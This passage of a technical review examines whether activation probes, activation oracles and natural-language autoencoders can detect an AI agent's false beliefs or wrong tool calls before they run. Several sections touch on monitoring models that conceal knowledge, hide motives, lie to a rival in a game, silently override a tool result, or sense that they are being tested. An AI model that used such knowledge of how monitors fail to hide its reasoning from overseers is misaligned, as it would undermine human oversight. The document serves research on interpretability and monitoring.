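The researchers add conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn scores into a list of possible answers. The list contains the right answer at a guaranteed rate, for example 90% of the time, as long as new cases resemble the examples. A list with only "true" indicates confidence, "true or neither" indicates doubt, and an empty list means that the statement doesn't seem to fit any of the classes. These lists are more useful for a gate than a score of 0.5, which might mean that the model is unsure or that the probe doesn't work on this kind of statement.

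Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" cases they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The ordinary probes could also answer "neither" by abstaining when conformal prediction gave no single answer, but they often confidently called such sentences true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, said "false" too often. The three-way probe did best, both on the subject it was trained on and on the other two.

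It also found that "true" and "false" were not exact opposites in the activations. When the researchers shifted the activations along its "true" direction just before the word that completes a statement, the correct word's probability changed more than a random word's. The standardised effect was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a difference-of-means direction. Unlike a probe's accuracy alone, this is some evidence that the models use the direction.

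A "neither" option would help with premises that the agent has never considered. If the migration agent has no view on whether another program needs the old tables, an ordinary probe would still put the claim on one side of its threshold, and the gate might record a belief the agent doesn't have. But the study used only single sentences with no conversation around them. In that setting, "this connection leads to the test copy" is "neither" for any model. It becomes "true" for the agent only because of a file in its context, and these experiments don't test whether the probe would detect that change.

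### Transfer to other tasks and texts

Nobody has thousands of labelled statements about one company's databases, so a gate would probably use a probe trained on other material. Its accuracy would then depend on how well truth probes transfer to new subjects.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on gradually harder statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts about cities also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on sentences that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on somewhat harder statements didn't help much with still harder ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the longer lists, but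 along a different direction from the one that worked for the shorter lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations likewise had AUROCs below 0.65 on sums with three.

*Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that probes for detecting errors in a model's own answers transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. The claim that the connection leads to the test copy is close to a single fact, but "A complete, recent backup exists" requires the model to combine a date, a time limit and the status of a job. A probe that works well on the first claim may therefore fail on the second.

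A probe's results also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a milder effect when it moved a probe from plain text to a chat format. The direction still worked, but all the scores shifted, so the old threshold no longer applied. A builder should therefore train the probe in the prompt format the gate will use.

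Transfer experiments usually change several things at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and had a model rewrite each one, with a right and a wrong answer, as a textbook passage, a patient's message, a clinical note and a casual post. They trained probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC on new textbook statements was 0.775, and it fell as follows:

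| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the probes had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60, little better than guessing. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA barely changed the AUROC (0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals), so the format was not the cause. The researchers suspect the way the exam writers made up wrong answers, though they reached this explanation only by ruling out others. It suggests that a probe partly learns how false statements in its training set tend to look. Servedio et al. (2025) raise a related worry that artificial true-or-false sentences are unrealistic, which limits how well results carry over to text that a model writes itself.

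Training a probe on a mix of all four writing styles helped somewhat, recovering 0.06 of AUROC on the three styles that the textbook probe had not seen. How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a probe for correct answers in Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when tested on other question sets. The advantage of similar probes in small Qwen and Gemma models collapsed.

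Thresholds transfer even less well than directions. In one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best cut-off for *p* ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. On average, *p* differed from the share of correct statements by 34 percentage points, and rescaling reduced the gap to about 14 points.

A high AUROC can hide this problem. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and applied it without changes to 15 further-trained versions of that model. The median AUROC on 200 new statements was 0.96. At thresholds where 1% of the negative cases raised a false alarm, the probe caught a median of 50% of the positive ones. At 5% false alarms, it caught 76%. Because a gate has to operate at one threshold, these detection rates are a better guide to its likely errors than the AUROC.

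### What activations add to the model's answers

Reading activations is useful only if they reveal something that the model's output doesn't. Most studies that test this use a slightly different kind of probe, which predicts whether the model's own answer is correct.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built an error detector from everything visible without activations. It used the prompt, the answer's wording and format, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. They then added activations from one layer and measured the gain,

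Δ = AUROC(output and activations) − AUROC(output).

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models had to recall the catalogue numbers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if the number didn't exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Output alone | Activations alone | Both | Gain |
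|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The activations looked most impressive on the recall task, but they added least there because the output alone already allowed near-perfect detection. A detector that used only the catalogue numbers Qwen had written reached an AUROC of 0.98. The largest gain from activations fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 in a better comparison, where the detector could use Llama's full explanation instead of only the option it had picked.

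One variant of the recall experiment was closer to a belief check. The researchers turned each of Qwen's catalogue numbers into a separate statement that the number exists, and read the activations for that statement. This raised the AUROC of the activations alone from 0.944 to 0.978, so having the model process a premise as a full sentence may work better than looking for the premise in the activations behind a tool call. The gain over the output was still only 0.0043.

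Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ask *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* and answer "mostly not". They calculated a difference-of-means direction from 50 labelled questions and tested it on 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. On three knowledge tests, this direction did worse than the model's own choice among lettered options in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26 points. It beat a weaker comparison, the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer, in 34 of the 36. Researchers who used only the weaker comparison could have concluded that the activations contain hidden knowledge.

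The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. On this test, the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers think that larger models' answers catch up with what their activations already contain. Probes may therefore be most useful where a model tends to repeat a claim that its activations mark as false, which is a different kind of error from being mistaken about a database.

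Asking the model directly can work about as well as using a probe. Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with the probability that a model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher on the two smaller models, but about the same on the two larger ones. The probe did clearly better than two other output signals: agreement between repeated answers and the randomness of the model's word choice.

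A probe may partly detect how hard a question is rather than what the model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from its own activations and then from a different model's. On standard tests, the other model's activations worked about as well. On Kazei's own set of questions, activations of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features such as the question's wording and subject. The margin was larger on two other question sets.

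A fairer test compares answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the researcher accounted for difficulty, but they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. For a gate, the equivalent test would compare agents that face the same migration, where some have read the new server's name and others have read only the old file.

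These results are less damaging for a belief check than they seem, because the check gets its facts from outside evidence. A probe that merely agrees with the agent's answers may be reading the agent's belief correctly. But it then gives the gate no information beyond those answers, which the gate could get by asking the agent.

### A probe that transfers better

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, attribute some of the transfer failures to the labels. They point out that correct and incorrect answers often differ in length or phrasing, so a probe can score well by detecting these differences and then fail on new data.

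They solve this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether that word is correct. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, True" and "Lyon, False" are labeled 1, while "Paris, False" and "Lyon, True" are labeled 0. Every answer appears equally often with both labels, so the probe can't predict the label from the answer's length or style. The added word alone doesn't predict the label either. To do better than guessing, the probe has to use the relation between the added word and the model's information about the answer.

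The researchers trained the probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on HaluEval, which covers made-up answers, and PopQA, which contains questions about obscure people and things.

| Model | Test | AUROC, new labels | AUROC, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
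| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The new labels did better in five of the six cases. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama, which fits the idea that ordinary labels let the probe rely on quirks of one data set. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

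These probes were small neural networks, and on TriviaQA they beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal. Mishra and colleagues gained only 0.04 from a neural network, mostly within the margin of error. The new labels may cause some of this disagreement. Whether "True" fits depends on a combination of the added word and the answer's correctness, and a linear probe can't calculate that combination from the two parts, so it can only detect it if the model has already computed it.

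An AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 shows that some information about correctness transfers between tests, but it is far too low for blocking actions. The probes also depend on the added word. When the researchers applied them to the end of an answer with no word added, the probes still worked on Gemma but performed close to chance on Llama, and the result on Qwen was not statistically significant. All three models are small, and the results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that larger models may need such probes less because their answers reveal more.

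### What the labels teach the probe

A builder labels statements by whether they are true, but a gate has to detect whether the model treats them as true. The two match for "Paris is in France" but can differ for less familiar facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." A builder can check a map and label this false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau treats it as neither true nor false. If the probe's training data contains many such sentences, training will fit the probe to any features that predict the labels, whether or not they reflect what the model treats as true.

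Keeping only famous facts avoids that problem but creates another, because famous truths also sound true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to separate what is true from what sounds true. Models first saw statements that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true. The experiment tested the models' judgements rather than a probe, but a builder could split a probe's data the same way, training it on obvious statements and testing it on surprising ones.

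Truth can also coincide with the answer that a task calls for. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had models play a game in which they should tell an ally the truth about a hidden number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true number is always the right reply, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish the two. In one model, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with rivals, because it followed the expected reply. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. It also had about twice as many training examples, but its score does show that the activations still encoded the true number. An agent's premises and its intended action also usually match, so a probe meant to detect "this is the test copy" might learn to detect "about to run the migration"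 if it is trained on ordinary sessions.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that a truth probe may instead measure how coherent or likely a text is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that it mainly measures whether the model is recalling something. When a model gives a wrong answer based on real associations with the subject, its activations look much like those behind a correct answer. Only errors without such associations look different. The migration agent's error would be of the first kind, because the agent did read about the test copy.

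In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that truth directions arise because false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement, so training rewards it for tracking whether statements are true.

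The same thing happened in a very small model trained on pairs such as a country and its capital. The model first memorised the usual pairs. Later it began to compare each pair it read with the one it had memorised, and a direction separating matches from mismatches emerged. "True" in this model means "usual in the training data". If the same holds for large models, a truth direction indicates agreement with what the model has learned, whether or not that is correct.

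Slocum and colleagues trained false facts into a model, and ordinary truth probes mostly classed them as true, which supports this reading. A belief check needs this behaviour, because a probe that classed a premise the agent believes as false would be checking facts and would miss the belief that led to the command.

Labelling statements according to the model's own answers, to get closer to its beliefs, trains the probe to predict what the model would say. It is easier to find that out by asking the model. The labels that matter most are for cases where the model's belief differs from the truth, from its answer, or from both. To label those cases, the builder needs another way of knowing what the model believes.

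One way to test a probe is to create the belief it should detect. *Social Priors* used models that had learned to treat one of four invented worlds as real and the other three as false, and it also negated every claim. If the probe tracks what a model holds true, negation should lower the scores for claims about the model's own world and raise them for claims about the other three. Sutradhar and Roger tried to make such test models easier to produce, with a single round of training that leads a model to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. On some tests this still falls short of training a separate model for each fact, but it improves as the number of training facts grows. Because the false fact is in the prompt, these models would resemble an agent that has read an outdated file more closely than models trained on false facts would.

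## Can activations reveal which premise the agent holds?

A truth probe scores a statement that someone has written down. That works for a premise on the gate's list, such as "this connection leads to the test copy". It doesn't help if the agent relies on a premise nobody listed, for example that the nightly backup also covers a second server. To find such a premise, a gate would have to recover the belief from the activations. Researchers have tried this with probes for particular facts about the agent's surroundings, and with language models that describe activations in words.

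### Probes for chosen variables

A builder can train a probe to choose between "true" and "false", or among several values of a variable, such as which database the agent believes it is connected to.

Early evidence that this works came from a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that the model's activations represented the state of the board and that this representation influenced its predictions. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe could read the representation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to an agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. Okcu and colleagues later built their key-and-door maze on this setup.

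The probe receives activations *h* from the end of the prompt, together with the coordinates (*x*, *y*) of one cell. It gives a probability to each of five labels: agent, goal, wall, open, and padding (outside the maze). The decoded content of the cell is the most probable label,

*ĉ*(*x*, *y*) = argmax_c *P*(*c* | *h*, *x*, *y*),

and repeating this for every cell produces a map. A small neural network labelled about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The maps were blurred. The network usually found the agent's true cell, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the agent. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps away, even in the largest mazes. That is a useful map of a maze, but a probe for the connected database can't be approximately right.

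Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's moves with the decoded maps. Among moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. A belief check is meant to find such cases, where a bad action makes sense given a false belief. But two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, so some mistakes will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. On average, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, slightly fewer than the roughly 87% that were optimal in the real maze. Some of the errors in the maps therefore probably come from the probe and not from the agent.

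Evidence that the agent uses what the probe reads is weak. Replacing activations in a single layer at the tokens the probe reads did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either in the text of the maze or just before the move.

The maps read from the agent's activations were 75% accurate before it reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards, while a separate decoder for its next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. A gate already has the proposed action, so activations recorded before the reasoning would be more useful, but they would not reveal any premise that the agent adopted while reasoning.

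The builder has to choose the variables in advance because the probe learns from labelled examples of each value. For the migration, the builder could run many sessions in which the files name the test copy, the live database or neither. As with truth probes, the labels should reflect the agent's likely belief, not the real connection. The probe can only choose among these labels, so if a colleague has set up a third database, it will still pick one of them. It also gives no information about the agent's beliefs about backups. Such probes therefore suit variables that come up in every session, such as the connected database or the account to be charged, but they can't detect a premise the builder didn't anticipate.

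### Asking a second model about the activations

A more open-ended method is to give the activations to another language model and ask about them in ordinary language. Early versions used a copy of the model with no extra training. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried this with activations from scientific documents. When asked for a document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A different prompt produced some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs degenerated into repeated text.

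LatentQA, by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, trains a decoder, itself a language model, to answer questions about a target model from its activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it, a commercial language model writes a control prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, meant to put a particular attribute into the target model's activations. It also writes questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers run the target model on the control prompt, save its activations, and train the decoder to answer the questions from them. They know the right answers because they chose the prompt, but the decoder may not generalise to beliefs that arise in other ways. *Doc2LoRA* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model.

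Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. Their oracle is a copy of the target model that takes activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the one from the target model, the oracle continues with

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|,

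where |·| is the length of a list of numbers, treated as a vector. The scaling gives activations from different layers the same strength.

The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA's questions, and others were yes-or-no questions based on seven classification tasks, including whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. These last examples need no human labels, so builders can make any number of them from any text.

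The tests differed from the training. The target models had learned secrets, or facts about invented people, that did not appear in the text they were reading:

| Task for the oracle | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word that the model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| Recover an instruction hidden in code in the prompt | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
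| Give facts about invented people (open-weight models) | about 14% | about 5% for an oracle without training |

An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% on the invented people. These are clear improvements, but an oracle that is wrong in 41% to 86% of cases can't be relied on to determine whether a migration should run. Karvonen and colleagues add that it often answers even when it has little evidence, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

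When asked directly, the target models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people. The oracle is mainly useful for models that conceal what they know, which an honestly mistaken agent doesn't do. If the gate can name the premise, asking the agent about it may work better than using the oracle.

An oracle's failure to mention a premise is also poor evidence that the agent doesn't hold it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can describe, and reports fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

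### When the decoder repeats the prompt

Activations carry traces of the text the model has read, so an oracle can rebuild part of that text and answer from it without detecting anything about the model's beliefs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this problem, called text inversion, as a main reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

In the migration, an oracle might reconstruct the line in the configuration file and infer that the agent believes it is on the test copy. This would be correct, but the gate already has the file, and any model could draw the same inference from it. The problem becomes serious if the agent has seen the live server's name but not used it, because an oracle that reconstructed the name would answer "live database" while the agent acted as if it were on the test copy.

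Researchers designed the test with invented people to rule out text inversion. They train the target model on biographies, then show it only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and ask the decoder for Maria's favourite food, which is stored in the model's weights but not stated in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced the test and found that LatentQA decoders did only slightly better than chance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test, and their results of 14% and 35% are better evidence that a decoder can recover more than the text.

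A gate needs a different control, because an agent's premises usually come from its context. Activations depend only on the model's weights and the text so far, so to change the belief without changing the text, the builder would have to change the weights or edit the activations. One option is a pair of models like Sutradhar and Roger's, where only one has learned to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. Both would be given the same false claim about the database. If the oracle gave the same answer for both, its answer would probably reflect the text rather than the belief.

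The wording of a question can also skew an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was being tested or deployed. Because an oracle may favour the option it reads last, the paper used both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a gate asks an oracle whether the agent believes it is working on the test copy or the live database, and measures the log-odds of "test copy", which are positive when the oracle favours that answer. If the log-odds are 2 when "test copy" comes last and −1 when it comes first, the average is 0.5, or a probability of about 62%. Asking in only one order would have given about 88% or 27%.

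### Translating activations without a question

An oracle still needs someone to ask about the right subject. Anthropic's latest method removes this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, called an explanation. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

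*L* = E |*h* − *AR*(*z*)|²,

where *AR*(*z*) is the reconstructed activation and E is the average over many activations and explanations. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, and later penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L* / *L*₀, where *L*₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If *L*₀ were 10 and *L* were 3, the fraction would be 0.7. The real systems reached 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

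A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the explanation is correct, so the researchers also tested the explanations on tasks with known answers. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tasks, so the results don't show that activations are needed.

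Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a harder test in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

One of the case studies comes close to a belief check. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this account. The model's earlier belief happened to be right,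 but an agent would make a mistake if it similarly trusted its earlier conclusion that it was working on the test copy over a tool result naming the live server. An explanation might reveal that conclusion.

The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that Sutradhar and Roger used, lists words instead of writing sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy training data and filters out spurious words. A list containing "test" and "database" could draw attention to a premise, but it wouldn't show what the agent believes about the two.

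### Detecting invented beliefs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations contain false claims at a substantial rate, and that more training didn't reduce it. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it. Another, about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned.

Most of the false claims fitted the subject, and claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. This is a problem for a gate, which needs the details. For example, the gate already has the information that the agent is preparing a database migration, but not whether the agent has the test copy or the live database in mind. An explanation that mentions a test database could just be a plausible guess, since developers often try out migrations on one.

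The researchers tried several ways of telling real content from invention:

- They compared claims with the original text. This exposes invented quotations but can't settle what the model believes.
- They ran the verbaliser on each of the last ten tokens. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true, although a guess that fits the subject could recur too.
- They deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a particular claim.
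- They edited the explanation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations.

The last control tests whether the model uses the content. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applying the resulting edit at a single token made odd answers much more common. A random edit had less effect. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, the edit worked only about half the time. A builder could likewise change "test copy" to "live database" and see whether the agent still proposed the migration.

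Researchers can also change the conditions that should produce a belief. Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, but Anthropic reports that the explanations suggested this belief in 26% of problems from a well-known coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate also changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, and when they edited the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious. The activation edits are stronger evidence than the changes to the tests, because text inversion alone could explain why different prompts produce different explanations.

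### Monitors in production

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on methods that translate activations into text, though the methods were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The interpretability team works on these methods partly because Claude Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning. The team mainly wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, rather than honest errors.

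A gate for honest errors can use an unreliable decoder if it treats the output as a list of things to check. If an explanation mentions a backup on a second server, the gate can add that premise to its list and look for the backup. If the decoder invented the premise, the gate makes one unnecessary query. A decoder error can do much more harm if the gate accepts "the agent knows this is the live database" as a fact and skips the query to the server.

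## Can a probe catch a wrong tool call before it runs?

A gate may be able to stop a bad action without finding out what the agent believes. Its builder can train a probe to detect wrong tool calls directly, which is a simpler task than detecting whether the model takes a certain statement to be true. The builder has a model make many calls, labels each one right or wrong, and trains a classifier on the activations that produced them.

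Nobody has to list premises for this, and labels are easy to get because many benchmarks include a correct call for each request. Suppose a user wants 5 miles in kilometres and the reference call is `convert(5, "mi", "km")`. The call `convert(5, "km", "mi")` runs without an error but is labelled "wrong".

Such a probe can detect wrong calls without identifying any belief. A model may produce a wrong call because it misread the request, guessed a missing value, or is bad at Java. The probe only needs some feature of the activations that occurs more often with wrong calls than with right ones. A high score is therefore a reason to pause and review the call, but it doesn't indicate which premise to check.

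In the migration example, such a probe cannot catch the error unless the text the model has read contains some sign of it, such as the live server's name in an earlier result. Suppose two agents have read the same files and both propose `migrate --apply`, but one is connected to the test copy and the other to the live database. Because the model and the text are the same, the activations are identical, and the probe gives both calls the same result.

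### Where the probe reads

Whoever builds the probe has to choose the tokens at which it reads activations. Activations at the last token of the prompt can reflect the request and the available tools, but not the arguments the model is about to write. Those at the last token of the call, usually a closing bracket, can reflect the whole call. The call has not run at that point, so it can still be stopped.

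Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, combined three readings from the model's last layer: one at the first token of the tool's name, one averaged over the arguments, and one at the closing bracket. They used only calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index, from Glaive, a public collection of requests paired with reference calls. The model produced each call without seeing the reference. After standardising the format, they labelled a call wrong if its tool or arguments differed from the reference. They then trained a small neural network to predict this label from the combined readings.

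The choice of tokens made little difference in a side experiment with Qwen-7B, where each of ten ways of combining them gave about 74% to 75% accuracy.

The best accuracy in the main experiment was 86.4%, for GPT-OSS-20B. But 1,824 of that model's 2,411 calls were correct, so a gate that let everything through would have been right 76% of the time. The detailed results convert into these error rates:

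| Model | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of passing every call | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 47% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 39% | 18% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 38% | 24% |

A simpler method was more accurate than the probe. The researchers had the model write each call three times and checked whether the versions agreed, which gave an accuracy of about 94% to 95% for all three models. The paper reports higher recall for the probe, but its figure for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.86, is an average over right and wrong calls. On wrong calls alone, the probe's recall was 0.53, compared with 0.79 for the agreement check. The probe caught more wrong calls than the agreement check only on Qwen-7B. The probe's main advantage is that the model has to write the call only once.

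### The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each on 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling. They trained a separate linear probe at every fifth layer, using the model's activations at the last token of the call.

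An automatic checker sorted the calls into correct ones and six kinds of error:

- syntax that a program can't parse
- an argument of the wrong data type
- an invented tool or argument name
- a call when none was needed
- a missing argument
- a plausible argument with the wrong value

Ordinary code can catch several of these errors. Wrong values are harder to catch because the call looks fine, and they are the closest to a false premise. They made up about 3% to 9% of most models' calls.

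After leaving out the least accurate models, the researchers found AUROCs above 0.80 for most models at most layers. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with around 8 billion. Probes worked best on the middle and late layers, so the last layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may not have been the ideal choice.

The probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training data. One experiment trained them on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. A second experiment swapped the two groups. Probes on many models scored above 0.75 in both experiments, and those on larger models scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher. Yeats and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

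Part of the result may come from the probe recognising the programming language rather than the error. The requests cover functions in Python, Java and JavaScript, and the models did much worse on the last two. Llama-3.3-70B got about 96% of its Python calls right, but only 58% in Java and 76% in JavaScript. From these figures, a detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript call, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for this model. If most kinds of error are concentrated in those two languages, a probe that recognises the language would also seem to transfer from one kind of error to another.

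The researchers also tested five smaller models on about 35,000 Glaive requests, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98. All the requests were for Python functions, so differences in programming language can't explain those scores. But when the researchers trained probes to spot wrong values on one of the two collections and tested them on the other, the AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75. A company's own tools may differ from both collections at least as much as the collections differ from each other.

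The appendix reports that when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes in later layers also flagged about 34% of correct calls for the largest models and 50% to 60% for models with around 8 billion parameters.

### Token probabilities and repeated samples

A probe should at least beat signals that need no access to activations. One is perplexity, which measures how unexpected the call's tokens were to the model that wrote them:

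PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the call and *p*ₜ the probability the model gave to token *t*. If the model was certain of every token, the perplexity is 1. For a call of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, it is about 1.35.

In Yeats and colleagues' tests, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with around 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. That is fairly strong for a measure that requires no training.

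Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, are much more pessimistic about such signals. They tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on Glaive, and kept requests with the same reference call from appearing in both training and test data. They summarise the AUROC of token probabilities and of agreement among five samples as 0.51 to 0.62. Their detailed results cover five of the models and vary more widely:

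| Model | Token probabilities | Agreement of five samples | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.672 | 0.180 | 0.967 |
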